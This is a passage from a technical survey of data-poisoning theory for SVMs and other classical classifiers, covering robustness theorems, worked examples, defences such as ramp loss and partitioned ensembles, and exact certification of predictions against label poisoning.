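0.083 + 0.03 × (1 + u) ≥ 3.000

which happens at u ≈ 96. The classifier then gets 97.7% of inputs wrong. At a 1% poisoning rate, the threshold rises to about 291.

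Repeating the calculation for other class means shows the effect of separation. All rows assume σ = 1 and a 3% poisoning rate.

| Class means | Clean error | Shift of the boundary | Error after the shift | Classifier reverses at u of about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 15.87% | 0.08 | 15.93% | 53 |
| ±2 | 2.28% | 0.12 | 2.36% | 96 |
| ±3 | 0.13% | 0.50 | 0.32% | 132 |

Moving the classes apart lowers the final error and makes a reversal harder, but it raises the error added by a shift from 0.06 to 0.18 percentage points. When the classes are far apart, few clean points lie near the margin to constrain the boundary. The claim that separation protects against poisoning therefore needs some care, although the added errors in this example are tiny.

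The restriction on w also makes the learner seem more resistant to poisoning than a real SVM, whose w can shrink gradually and pass through zero. At w = 0 and b = 0, every point is inside the margin. The clean points pull w upwards with an average force of 2, and the poisoned points pull it downwards with a force of 0.03u. If u exceeds 67, the downward pull is stronger and w ends up negative. At a 1% poisoning rate, the threshold is 200, compared with 291 when w is restricted. The usual penalty on w² doesn't change these numbers because its slope at w = 0 is zero. Suya and colleagues leave the case of an unrestricted w to future work.

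In one dimension, the boundary also cannot tilt, and tilting it was how one poisoned point raised the error in the earlier two-dimensional examples. A theory of real data has to account for many directions at once.

### When flipped labels do almost no harm

In *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, Talwar (2020) proves that if the data satisfy certain conditions, flipping the labels of a fixed share of the training points barely changes an SVM's accuracy on clean data. This share doesn't shrink as the number of features grows. The adversary may choose any points to relabel but cannot move them. The inputs have length at most 1, and the learner minimises the total hinge loss with an upper limit on the weight norm ‖w‖.

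The proof places three conditions on the clean data. First, some linear classifier separates them with a margin of at least C/√d, where C is a constant unrelated to the SVM's penalty for errors. Second, the data come from a small number of clusters, each nearly isotropic (its variance is about the same in every direction) and log-concave (the logarithm of its density is a concave function). Log-concave distributions, which include normal distributions and uniform distributions on convex shapes, have a single peak and tails that fall at least exponentially, so extreme points are rare. Third, the cluster centres lie no farther from the origin than about the margin.

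The proof assumes a condition that Talwar calls "dense pancakes". For a point z and a direction w, the pancake is the thin, flat slice of clean points whose signed scores in that direction are within a small distance τ of the score of z. The condition is that for every direction, nearly all points have a pancake containing at least a share ρ of the clean data, so few points are isolated from the rest in any direction.

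Suppose the poisoned SVM misclassifies a clean point z. The points in z's pancake have nearly the same score, so they are all misclassified or well inside the SVM's margin, and each pulls on w with the full force of the hinge loss. Every clean point lies on the correct side of the true boundary by at least the margin γ, so each point in the pancake pulls w towards the true direction by at least γ, for a total of about ργ times the number of clean points. The other clean points never pull the wrong way. The forces must balance at the SVM's solution, so the corrupted points must supply an opposing force at least this large. If they can't, the SVM classifies z correctly.

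(The limit on ‖w‖ complicates this argument slightly. When it applies, one has to measure the forces at right angles to w, and γ becomes √(γ² − τ²).)

Whether the SVM withstands poisoning then depends on how strongly the corrupted points can pull w in the same direction. Suppose there are 100,000 normally distributed training points of length about 1 in 10,000 dimensions. A typical point extends only about 0.01 in any given direction. An adversary who wants to pull w in a chosen direction could flip the labels of the 1,000 points that extend furthest along it. Those points extend only about 0.029 on average, so their combined force is about 29. An adversary who can insert 1,000 copies of a single point of length 1 gets a force of 1,000.

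This is why Talwar finds that the SVM tolerates a constant share of flipped labels, but only a share of arbitrary inserted points proportional to γρ. If the margin is C/√d, this second share goes to zero as the dimension d grows.

The theorem has demanding conditions. For normally distributed clusters with a standard deviation of 1/√d in each direction, an error of at most 1% requires a margin of about 12/√d. With 784 features, that is 0.43, even though no input is longer than 1. Some clean points may violate the margin condition, but they then count as corrupted, and the guarantee on the error weakens by their share.

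The number of training points must also exceed a multiple of d. With 784 features, the proof requires at least 10,000 points even under the most favourable assumptions, so it doesn't apply to the 100 images used in 2012. With fewer points than features, an SVM can usually find a direction that fits every training point and leaves a new one isolated.

### Three points that defeat a convex loss

*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010) had earlier proved what seems to be the opposite for boosting algorithms that minimise a convex loss, with only random label errors in the training data. For any such loss and any noise rate between 0 and one half, Long and Servedio constructed a data set that a linear classifier separates perfectly, but on which the algorithm misclassifies half of the examples after training with the noisy labels. According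 to *The perils of being unhinged* (2021), the result covers the exponential loss of AdaBoost and the logistic loss.

The theorem requires a differentiable loss, so it doesn't formally include the hinge loss, but the same data set defeats that loss too. It has four positive examples in two dimensions, two of them identical:

- The "large margin" example is at (1, 0).
- The two "penalizers" are at (γ, −γ).
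- The "puller" is at (γ, 5γ).

The classifier that predicts the sign of the first coordinate gets all four right, with a margin of γ. Let γ = 0.02, and suppose the training set contains many copies of each example, with a random 10% of the copies mislabelled. The classifiers have no bias term and no penalty on w. The table compares the correct classifier w = (50, 0), which has zero loss on clean labels, with the one that minimises the hinge loss on the noisy labels, w = (1, 9.8).

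| Example | Score with (50, 0) | Average loss | Score with (1, 9.8) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin | 50 | 5.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Penalizer | 1 | 0.2 | −0.18 | 1.14 |
| Penalizer | 1 | 0.2 | −0.18 | 1.14 |
| Puller | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 5.7 | | 2.68 |

The correct classifier gives the large-margin example a score of 50, so every copy with a false label has a loss of 51. To avoid this loss, the learner reduces the first weight to 1. The three other examples then need a larger second weight to reach the margin. The puller extends five times as far in that direction as a penalizer and outweighs both penalizers, so the second weight rises and puts them on the wrong side. The classifier now mislabels half of the examples, which is no better than guessing.

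The SVM fails suddenly when the noise rate η passes about 4.4%. Below that rate it returns to (50, 0) and makes no mistakes, but above it half of its predictions are wrong. Raising the first weight by 1 and lowering the second by 0.2, starting from (1, 9.8), leaves the puller's score unchanged and raises each penalizer's score by 0.024. The penalizers' loss then falls by 0.048 × (1 − 2η) in total, while the loss of the large-margin example rises by η, so the step lowers the total loss only if η is below about 4.4%.

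Strong regularisation prevents the failure in this example. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² and the loss averaged over the data, the SVM classifies all four examples correctly once λ exceeds 0.012, as does the mean classifier. But Long and Servedio show that regularisation does not always protect boosting. Stopping the algorithm early doesn't help, and for every limit on the sum of the absolute weights, they construct a data set where the error is still close to one half.

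Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the failure to the restriction to linear classifiers, not to the convex loss. The example supports them, because a classifier that can score each of the three positions separately could follow the majority label at each, and 90% of the labels there are correct. Long and Servedio had similarly observed that their construction forces the learner to choose between many errors with a small loss and a few with a large loss. A sufficiently flexible classifier can make the loss equally small for all errors by giving every input a low score. A linear SVM doesn't have this flexibility, because it is linear by definition.

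### What separates the two results

Both results assume a margin, and the three-point data set also satisfies a version of the dense-pancake condition. The penalizers make up half of the data, so a pancake around one of them always contains at least half of the clean points. The two settings differ in how large a mislabelled point's component in a single direction can be, relative to the margin. Under Talwar's assumptions, a typical point has a component of about 1/√d in any direction, which is no more than the margin. In the three-point example, the large-margin point has a component 50 times the margin, always in the same direction, so a few copies with false labels can outweigh many with correct ones.

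The general lemma behind Talwar's theorem applies to both cases. For the three-point data, it compares the penalizers' pull towards the true direction, 0.5 × 0.02 × (1 − η), with the pull of all the mislabelled points, 0.265η. The first is larger while η is below 3.6%, so the lemma guarantees that an SVM classifies the penalizers correctly up to that rate. The true breaking point is 4.4%, so the guarantee is nearly as good as possible in this example.

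A constant share of errors is tolerable because the clusters are isotropic and log-concave and their centres lie near the origin. Talwar cites earlier proofs that without such assumptions, on the worst data with margin γ, a learner that minimises a convex loss can only tolerate a noise rate proportional to γ times its target error rate. For a margin of 0.02 and a target error rate of 5%, that product is 0.1%. The hinge loss is close to optimal among convex losses by this measure.

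The comparison also helps explain the measurements on real data. The ratio of separation to spread is high when points vary little along w relative to the distance between the classes, which is close to what the proof needs. But Talwar's condition covers every direction and the ratio measures only one, so a data set could have a high ratio and still be vulnerable in another direction.

### Fitting every false label

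A hard-margin SVM has to fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, prove that it can still be nearly as accurate as possible when the number of features p is much larger than the number of training points n.

In their model, the two classes have their centres at μ and −μ, and the features vary around these centres independently, possibly after a rotation. An adversary may corrupt a small constant share η of the labels. With high probability, the error measured against the noisy labels is at most

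η + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/p)

where c is a constant. The η is unavoidable in general, since no classifier can predict random label errors. The second term also bounds the error measured against the true labels. It becomes small when ‖μ‖ is large compared with the fourth root of p. With 10,000 features the fourth root is 10, while the random variation around the centre can have a length of about 100. The classes can therefore be close together compared with the length of the noise in each point.

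The many irrelevant features make this possible. Each training point has its own random pattern in them, nearly at right angles to the patterns of the others. The SVM can use a mislabelled point's pattern to give that point the required score, which hardly affects new inputs because their patterns are different. Chatterji and Long compare the irrelevant features to the slack variables of the soft-margin SVM. They also prove that during training, no example's loss is more than a constant multiple of another's. A mislabelled point therefore can't gain the outsized influence it has in the three-point example.

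One simulation used 100 training points, with 5% of the labels flipped at random, and between 100 and 3,000 features. The first 100 features each matched the true label 70% of the time, and the others were coin flips. The classifier fitted all the training labels in each of the 500 repetitions. As the number of features grew, the test error first fell and then rose again, because the irrelevant features eventually outweighed the useful ones. The theorem requires the number of features to be larger than a multiple of n² log n, where n is the number of training points. For 100 points, n² log n is about 46,000, so the simulation suggests that the effect appears with far fewer features than the proof requires.

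The result does not cover crafted points. The adversary in this model can only change labels, using a rule that applies to the whole distribution, and it does not see the training set. All points, including those with false labels, keep their ordinary positions and lengths. In the earlier calculation for high-dimensional data, one inserted point a tenth as long as the others can turn the boundary of a hard-margin SVM by 45°.

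### A limit for every learner

For any learner, insertion is harder to withstand than label flipping. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied a model in which an adversary with unlimited computing power chooses the input and label of each training example with probability η; otherwise the example is genuine. The adversary knows the true classifier, the data distribution and the state of the learning algorithm. According to *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026), the lowest error that any learner can guarantee in this model is about η/(1 − η) if its classifier always gives the same answer to the same input.

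To see why, suppose that two possible true classifiers disagree on only one input, x*, which makes up a share q of the clean data. The training set contains x* with its correct label at a rate of (1 − η)q. The adversary uses its whole budget to add x* with the wrong label, at a rate of η. If q = η/(1 − η), x* appears equally often with each label, so no algorithm can tell which classifier is the true one, however much data it has. Whichever label it chooses for x*, in one of the two cases it is wrong on a share q of the clean data.

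The fraction η/(1 − η), the ratio of poisoned points to clean ones, is the poisoning rate. So at a poisoning rate of 3%, no learner can guarantee an error below about 3% on all possible data. Suya and colleagues similarly call an attack effective if it adds more error than the poisoning rate. By that standard, the attacks on 1s and 7s failed, while those on Enron increased the error by about ten times the poisoning rate.

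A learner can halve the limit by predicting each label for x* half of the time, which makes its error q/2 whichever classifier is true. Researchers had known since the 1990s that no learner can do better than this, but the methods that reached it needed enormous samples. Blanc gives an algorithm that gets arbitrarily close with a reasonable number of examples. However, the algorithm must repeatedly minimise the number of training errors, which is NP-hard for linear classifiers.

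The limit applies to worst-case data. An SVM can do much better on data that meet Talwar's conditions, where its error doesn't depend on the share of corrupted points as long as this share is small enough. But Li (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, proves that the limit of η/(2(1 − η)) for randomised classifiers still holds for data with a margin and log-concave clusters if there are enough clusters. With a hard margin, this takes at least (1 − η)/η clusters, or 33 when η is 3%. Some of the clusters then contain so little of the data that the adversary can match them point for point.

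### Tolerating a constant share of inserted points

In Talwar's analysis, an SVM tolerates a constant share of flipped labels, but the share of inserted points it tolerates shrinks with the margin. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024), by Shen, shows that under similar assumptions a modified SVM also tolerates a constant share of inserted points. The learner first gives each training point a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weighted variance is limited in every direction. It then minimises the weighted hinge loss. Many inserted points that pull the same way would increase the variance in that direction, so the learner has to reduce their weights.

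*Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Zeng and Shen, 2025) extends the method to classifiers that use only s of the d features. The number of training examples needed then grows roughly with s² and only slowly with d.

In these theorems, "constant" means that the tolerated share doesn't depend on the dimension or the target error, but the share can still be tiny. Zeng and Shen prove their result for a noise rate of at most 2⁻²⁸, so a training set would need about 268 million examples before the theorem covered even one poisoned point. They say that more careful constants would raise the limit to 2⁻⁹ divided by the square of the number of clusters, which is one in 2,048 for two clusters. Li gives the limit in Shen's published version as 2⁻³².

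Li shows that part of the problem lies in the method itself, not just in a loose proof. An adversary can add harmful points without exceeding a limit on the variance. Suppose that 1% of the points are poisoned and the clean data have a standard deviation of σ in some direction. Poisoned points at a distance of 10σ add 0.01 × 100σ² = σ² to the variance, about as much as the clean data contribute. If there are also genuine points at that distance, the learner can't tell which ones to remove. The poisoned points then pull with a force of 0.01 × 10σ = 0.1σ per training point. In general, if a fraction η of the points is poisoned, the force is proportional to √η, which is much larger than η when η is small.

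Also limiting the average fourth power of the distance would expose these points, since they would add 100σ⁴ to it. Li proves that using higher powers lets the method tolerate more poisoning, but computing time rises steeply and the improvement stops well below one half. These limits apply only to methods that assess the data solely through such averages, and another kind of algorithm might do better.

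## Which learners resist better, and at what price?

A defender can rarely choose the data but can choose the learner. How well a learner resists poisoning depends on how much a single poisoned point can affect it and how the effects of several points add up.

### Stronger regularisation

In an SVM without a free bias, one inserted point x_c can move w by at most C‖x_c‖, and k points of that length can move it by at most kC‖x_c‖. Lowering C reduces both limits, but it also makes the penalty on w relatively stronger, which can cause underfitting by stopping the classifier from learning genuine patterns.

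Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, show both effects with logistic regression. They drew 16 training points per class from two Gaussian clouds and added one poisoned point. This point moved the boundary a long way without regularisation but only slightly with strong regularisation, when its position also made little difference.

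They then used 5,000 training images for each of three tasks and replaced up to 35% of them with poisoned images. A high, fixed λ kept the error fairly steady under attack but raised it on clean data, especially on the task of telling aeroplanes from frogs. With no regularisation, or with a λ chosen on clean data, the classifier did well before the attack, but its error rose steeply once the data were poisoned.

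They choose λ on a small set of trusted examples, here 500 or 1,000 images. The best λ rose as they added more poison and then levelled off. The error under attack increased only moderately, and the classifier lost almost no accuracy on clean data. A larger trusted set did not always help, because the attacker in these experiments also knew the trusted set. The method also requires examples that nobody has tampered with.

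SVMs behave similarly when the training set is small. With 500 training images of 8s and 9s and up to 125 poisoned ones, linear SVMs had a higher error with C = 100 than with C = 0.01, and RBF SVMs had a higher error with C = 100 than with C = 1. In tests on 300 photographs of faces, the SVMs with the larger C also had the higher error.

But stronger regularisation can also make poisoning more damaging. On the Enron spam data, where the defender first discarded points far from the centre of their class, raising λ from 0.009 to 0.9 generally increased the error that the same poisoned points caused. A strongly regularised classifier probably cannot fit both the poisoned and the clean points, so it gets more of the clean ones wrong. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues mention this result but say it is not directly comparable with theirs, because the attacker faces different constraints.

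Lowering C also doesn't change the ratio of poisoned to clean points. Once every weight has reached C, 30 poisoned points among 1,000 clean ones together have 3% of the clean points' total weight, however small C is. Regularisation is therefore most useful against a few poisoned points in a small training set, as in the 2012 experiment.

### Losses that stop growing

Another option is to limit the loss itself. The ramp loss is the hinge loss with a ceiling:

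min(1, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)))

The ramp loss is flat below a score of 0, so a misclassified point no longer affects the boundary. *Safe Sample Screening for Robust Support Vector Machine* (2019) gives a more general version in which the maximum loss can be higher. The ramp loss also reduces the number of support vectors, as *Local Duality for Sparse Support Vector Machines* (2026) notes, because points on the flat part have zero weight. The more robust classifier here is therefore also the one with fewer support vectors.

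The example with 50 positive points at (1, 0) and 50 negative points at (−1, 0) shows the effect of the ceiling. The table gives the test error after an adversary adds one positive point, with C = 1 and no free bias. As before, the test inputs are at (1, z) and (−1, z), where z is normally distributed.

| Poisoned point | Error with hinge loss | Error with ramp loss |
|---|---|---|
| (−101, 0) | 100% | 0% |
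| (−8, 3) | 37% | 0% |
| (−1.8, 2) | 24% | 24% |
| (0, 1) | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The ceiling on the loss makes the two most harmful points harmless. To fit the point at (−8, 3), the SVM would have to change w from (1, 0) to (1, 3), which adds 4.5 to the penalty but removes a loss of only 1. Fitting the point at (−1.8, 2) requires only w = (1, 1.4), which adds 0.98, slightly less than the loss of 1 it removes, so the SVM still fits that point. In this example, no single point can do noticeably more damage than this to the ramp-loss SVM.

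For any classifier, the total ramp loss of k poisoned points is between 0 and k. The classifier that minimises the poisoned objective therefore has a clean objective at most kC above the lowest possible, wherever the poisoned points are. Since a misclassified clean training point has a loss of 1, each additional poisoned point raises the limit on the number of misclassified clean training points by one. The limit does not cover test inputs, whose error can still reach 24% in the example.

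This does not limit how far w moves. The ramp loss is not convex, so two very different classifiers can have almost the same total loss, and one poisoned point can change which of them has the lower loss. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) shows that the ramp loss tolerates label errors that are equally likely everywhere, but also notes that it makes training harder. According to *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties* (2025), the increase in computing time may be prohibitive.

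Standard solvers reach only a local minimum, and which one they reach depends on the starting point. Suppose the solver starts from the ordinary SVM's solution after the adversary has added the point at (−101, 0). That solution misclassifies all 100 clean points, which puts them on the flat part of the ramp loss, where small changes to the classifier don't change their loss. The solver therefore stays at that solution, with an error of 100%, although a far better one exists.

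Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014), in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, analyse a related SVM that ignores a fixed share μ of the training points, those with the worst scores. They calculate its breakdown point, the largest share of points an adversary can replace without being able to make the classifier's parameters arbitrarily large. With a bounded kernel, this share is exactly μ if

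ν − μ ≤ 2(r − 2μ)

Here r is the smaller class's share of the training data and ν − μ is the total weight of the support vectors. Each class must supply half of this weight, and no point can supply more than 1/n. With 200 points, half in each class, and μ = 10%, the adversary can replace 20 points of one class, and the learner may then wrongly ignore 20 more. The remaining 60 can supply a weight of at most 60/200 = 0.3, so ν − μ can be at most 0.6. With μ = 20%, the limit drops to 0.2.

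Since ν − μ is also the minimum share of support vectors, a classifier that tolerates more outliers must also be simpler. Kanamori and colleagues tested the formula on 200 points arranged in two spirals. Whenever the settings violated it, the worst test error in 30 repetitions was close to 50%. The guarantee is weak, however, because a classifier with moderate weights can still make many mistakes.

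A newer method ignores suspicious points only temporarily. *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Haddock, Ma and Rebrova, 2026) modifies a standard training method that adjusts the classifier to one random example at a time. At each step, the modified version draws k examples, keeps the share q with the lowest loss and picks one of those at random. If every clean example has a lower loss than every corrupted one, the chance of picking a corrupted example is at most exp(−2k(p − q)²), where p is the clean share. With k = 100 and p = 0.9, this upper bound is 13.5% for q = 0.8 and about one in 66 million for q = 0.6.

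A low q is safer but slows training, because the examples with the lowest loss change the classifier very little. In tests that included the regularised hinge loss, medium values of q often did better than both extremes. But the assumption about losses suits random corruption better than poisoning. In the example above, the point at (0, 1) has no loss once it has turned the boundary.

### Nearest neighbours

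The k-nearest-neighbour classifier has no weight vector for an adversary to move. Suppose 11 neighbours vote 9 to 2 on an input. Each point an adversary inserts close to that input adds one vote for the minority and pushes out the most distant of the 11 neighbours. In the worst case, every neighbour pushed out belonged to the majority, so the vote goes to 8–3, 7–4 and 6–5, and the fourth inserted point makes it 5–6 and flips the prediction.

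An inserted point affects only inputs that have it among their k nearest neighbours. With 1,000 training points and k = 11, a typical training point is a neighbour of about 1.1% of inputs, and it changes the prediction only where the vote is otherwise almost tied. A linear classifier uses the same weight vector w for every input, so a poisoned point can cause errors far away from it. In the example, the point at (0, 1) turns the boundary by 45°, and the SVM then misclassifies a positive input at (1, −2), more than three units from the poisoned point. The 11 nearest neighbours of that input are all clean points at (1, 0).

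A poisoned point's local effect can still cover a large region. If k = 1, a positive point at (−1, 0.01) becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every negative test input above the horizontal axis, which makes the error 25%. The affected region is so large because the clean points are all at height 0. If the 50 negative training points were spread out like the test inputs, a poisoned point between two of them would capture half of the gap between them, or about 1% of negative inputs on average. With k = 11 and the original data, the adversary needs six points at (−1, 0.01) to cause the same 25% error, and the first five don't raise the error.

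In many dimensions, one poisoned point may affect a nearest-neighbour classifier's predictions everywhere. Suppose each input has 784 independent, normally distributed features with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Two random inputs are then about √(2 × 784) ≈ 40 apart, but each is only about 28 from the centre, so a poisoned point placed there becomes the nearest neighbour of practically every input. With k = 1, that point determines practically every prediction. With k = 11, it has one of the 11 votes, and six such points form a majority. Pixels in real images are far from independent, so this is an extreme case, but it shows that the damage stays local only when the data have few effective dimensions.

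In a k-nearest-neighbor classifier, a larger k makes the vote harder to overturn, but it also makes the classifier less sensitive to real detail because the vote includes points less similar to the input.

### Trees, forests and bagging

A decision tree classifies an input with a series of questions, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than 0.5. The training algorithm picks each question to separate the classes as well as possible. Only the order of the feature values affects this choice, so a point at −101 has no more influence than a point at −2. In the example, a tree would still divide the data at x₁ = 0 after the adversary added the positive point at (−101, 0). A deeper tree might also label the area around that point positive, but no ordinary test input lies there.

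A tree has a different weakness. If two candidates for its first question are almost equally good, one inserted point can change which one the tree uses, and everything below it may then change. This can flip many individual predictions, but overall accuracy need not fall much, since both questions separated the data about equally well.

Bagging reduces this instability by training many classifiers on random samples of the training set, drawn with replacement, and letting them vote. A random forest applies bagging to decision trees and also picks a random subset of features to consider at each question. Each sample is usually as large as the training set, so with one poisoned point among 100 clean ones, about 63% of the samples contain the poisoned point. Most of the classifiers are therefore trained on it, and a majority vote is not guaranteed to cancel its effect.

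If each sample consists of only 10 draws, the poisoned point gets into 9.5% of the samples. With seven poisoned points, 49% of the samples contain at least one, and with eight, 54% do. The prediction for an input therefore survives seven poisoned points if there are very many classifiers and all the uncontaminated ones agree. The drawback is that each classifier learns from only 10 examples.

Laishram and Phoha (2016), in *Curie*, object that an earlier ensemble defence took a lot of computing power because it trained between 3 and 50 classifiers. They also note that its designers had not tested it against optimised poisoned points.

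### One part of the data for each voter

An ensemble can limit the effect of a poisoned point more strictly by dividing the training set into parts that do not overlap and training one classifier on each. Suppose 50 classifiers vote 36 to 14. An inserted point falls in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Ten points can therefore reduce the majority to 26–24 at worst, and an eleventh could produce a tie.

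This works whatever the poisoned points look like and however badly each one damages its own classifier. It requires a fixed rule that assigns each point to a part based on that point alone, for example by a calculation on its pixel values. If the assignment depended on the rest of the data, one insertion could move many other points between parts and change many votes. Altering an existing point can affect two parts, the one it leaves and the one it joins, so five alterations could do as much as ten insertions.

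Splitting the data lowers accuracy because each classifier trains on only a fraction of it. With 5,000 images and 50 parts, each classifier would have 100 images, the same number as the SVMs in the 2012 experiment. A single poisoned image might ruin one of these classifiers but would change only one vote. Fewer parts would make each classifier more accurate, but the adversary would then need fewer poisoned points to overturn the vote. Researchers have worked out exact certificates of how many poisoned points such an ensemble's prediction can withstand.

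### Filtering out suspicious points

A defender can also keep an ordinary SVM and try to remove the poisoned points before training. Laishram and Phoha designed a filter to do this against the 2012 attack. It first clusters the training points without their labels, using DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points lying close together in dense regions. It then adds the label as an extra coordinate and measures how far each point is from the other members of its cluster. If one point in a cluster of 100 has the wrong label, it differs from the other 99 in the extra coordinate, while each of them differs only from the mislabeled point. The filter removes the points with unusually large distances.

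They tested the filter on 2,500 images of 0s and 1s with 25 to 125 poisoned images, and report that it found most of the poisoned ones. But the attack was not designed to avoid the filter. Comparing distances also becomes less informative as the share of false labels in a cluster grows, and it fails completely when half the labels are false.

*Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2021) reports that Steinhardt, Koh and Liang studied two simpler filters in 2017, one that removes points outside a sphere and one that removes points outside a slab between two parallel planes. Their certified defences give upper limits on the damage from poisoned points that pass the filter. The limits were reassuring for images of 1s and 7s and for photographs of dogs and fish, but the three researchers also found that data with many dimensions leave an adversary more room to get past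 such filters.

Later experiments confirmed this concern. The defender could use any of five common filters to discard the most suspicious 5% of each class. Attacks that ignored the filters had failed, but attacks that took them into account raised the error of a linear SVM from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, at a poisoning rate of 3%. These figures are for the filter that worked best. A filter that stops a standard attack may therefore offer little protection against an adversary who expects it.

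Instead of judging points by their appearance, the learner could search for the subset of points with the widest margin. Ding and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete even for a very simple type of SVM, which separates a single class from the origin. The proof translates a logic puzzle with yes-or-no variables into a training set:

1. For each variable, there are two points on opposite sides of the origin, and there is one additional pair. No boundary can separate both points of a pair from the origin, so the learner has to discard one of them. This choice sets the variable to yes or no.
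2. The learner may discard only as many points as there are pairs, so it has to keep all the others. These represent the conditions of the puzzle.
3. The margin reaches a certain width only if the choices satisfy every condition.

An algorithm that always found the widest margin quickly could therefore solve any such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists consider impossible. The proof also rules out fast methods that get arbitrarily close to the widest margin, but not rougher approximations. In a version with three variables, the margin is 0.5 if the puzzle has a solution and at most about 0.495 if it doesn't, so a method that could be off by 5% could not tell the two cases apart.

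Finding poisoned points by leaving points out becomes harder as the number of possible combinations grows. If the learner knows that at most one of 101 points is poisoned, it can leave out each point in turn and compare the 101 margins. In the example, a hard-margin SVM has a margin of 0.71 with the poisoned point at (0, 1) and a margin of 1 without it, while leaving out any single clean point keeps the margin at 0.71. With five poisoned points among 105, the learner has about 97 million subsets to compare, and the subset with the widest margin may still contain poisoned points.

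Because of this result, Ding and colleagues return to DBSCAN and ask how much clean data it needs. The idea is that genuine points lie in dense regions, and an adversary with only a few points can't create a dense region elsewhere. They prove that the number of points required depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which counts the directions in which the data really vary, and not on the number of features. This reduces the amount of clean data needed for images, whose pixels are highly correlated.

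The number still grows very quickly with the intrinsic dimension ρ, because one factor in it is (Δ/δ)^(2ρ), where Δ is the diameter of the data and δ is the radius within which DBSCAN counts neighbours. If Δ is ten times δ, this factor is 10,000 for ρ = 2 and 10²⁰ for ρ = 10. The theorem helps explain why filtering is easier on simple data, but it can't guarantee that a filter will work on a realistic set of images.

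### Comparing learners under the same attack

These defences limit different things, so comparing them directly requires experiments that use the same attack on several learners. *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares a linear SVM, logistic regression and a random forest of 100 trees, trained on up to 15,000 examples. When the attacker changed 10% of the labels at random, the forest lost 0.21 percentage points of accuracy on handwritten digits, while logistic regression lost 3.74. On news articles, the SVM lost 7.63 points and logistic regression 8.01.

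But when the attacker chose examples that a substitute model had classified with high confidence, the forest's accuracy on the news articles fell by 13.68 points, from 76.81% to 63.13%, the most notable drop under this attack. This fits the earlier finding that false labels far from the boundary often do more harm than those near it.

A small drop in accuracy can also be misleading. On the news articles, logistic regression fell from 88.4% accuracy on clean data to about 80.4% after the random label flips, but it was still more accurate than the forest trained on clean labels. The experiments used only three random seeds, and the preprint gives two different figures for one of its results on evasion attacks, so small differences between the learners mean little. Its SVM also used the squared hinge loss, which doesn't limit the influence of a misclassified point.

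Forests also stood up well to inserted points in tests on digits, but attackers had optimised those poisoned images against SVMs and other linear classifiers. The gradient method of 2012 doesn't work on a forest, because moving a training point slightly usually leaves the trees unchanged. An attack designed for forests might do more damage.

The same problem affects comparisons between SVMs. Poisoned points generally work best against a classifier regularised about as strongly as the one the attacker designed them for. A strongly regularised SVM will therefore look more robust than it is if the points come from an attack on a weakly regularised one. The infinity-norm SVM did well against an attack designed for ordinary SVMs, while the kernel correction did poorly once attackers adapted to it. A fair ranking would need an attack optimised against each learner, with the same number of points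 and the same feasible set.

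## Can one compute how many poisoned points a prediction survives?

A certificate for a test input guarantees that its prediction will stay the same however an adversary chooses up to a given number of poisoned points. A failed attack does not guarantee this, since a better attack might succeed. An exact certificate gives the largest number of poisoned points that the prediction is certain to survive. Other certificates give a lower bound, which is safe to rely on but may understate that number.

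### A training problem inside the adversary's problem

Retraining the classifier on every possible poisoned training set would show how many poisoned points a prediction survives, but there are usually too many sets to try. An adversary who can flip up to five labels has about 21,700 options with 20 training points and about 8 trillion with 1,000. If the adversary can change features instead, the number of options is infinite.

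SVMs allow a shortcut, because one can check whether a set of weights solves the training problem without running the training. In an SVM without a bias term, the weights α are a solution if every training point i satisfies

- y_i f(x_i) = 1 + u_i − v_i
- α_i u_i = 0
- (C − α_i) v_i = 0

where α_i lies between 0 and C, and u_i and v_i are at least 0. Here u_i is the amount by which the signed score exceeds 1, and v_i is the hinge loss. The conditions describe the familiar reserve points, margin support vectors and error support vectors.

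These conditions can replace the inner training problem. A solver then searches over the poisoned labels and the weights together, subject to the conditions, to find the test score least favourable to the clean prediction. If that score has the same sign as the clean score, no permitted poisoning changes the prediction. Mei and Zhu made the same replacement in 2015, but they solved the resulting problem only approximately, which can find attacks but cannot rule them out.

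The conditions still multiply unknowns by each other, which makes them hard to solve exactly. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, remove these products for label flips. Their method, LabelCert, replaces each product α_i y_i with a new variable z_i and adds four linear inequalities:

−α_i ≤ z_i ≤ α_i and α_i − C(1 − y_i) ≤ z_i ≤ C(1 + y_i) − α_i

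The inequalities force z_i to equal α_i if y_i is 1 and −α_i if y_i is −1. A label can take only these two values, so the replacement is exact. Similar inequalities handle the other products. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a problem in which everything is linear but some variables must be whole numbers. It has three yes-or-no variables per training point: one for its label, one for whether it may score above 1 and one for whether it may have a loss. Standard solvers search the combinations and use bounds to discard groups that cannot contain the answer. But the problem is NP-hard and gets much harder as the number of labels grows.

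### From SVMs to very wide neural networks

The same program can certify some neural networks, because a very wide network behaves like an SVM with a particular kernel, the neural tangent kernel:

k(x, x′) = the average of ∇f(x)·∇f(x′) over random starting weights

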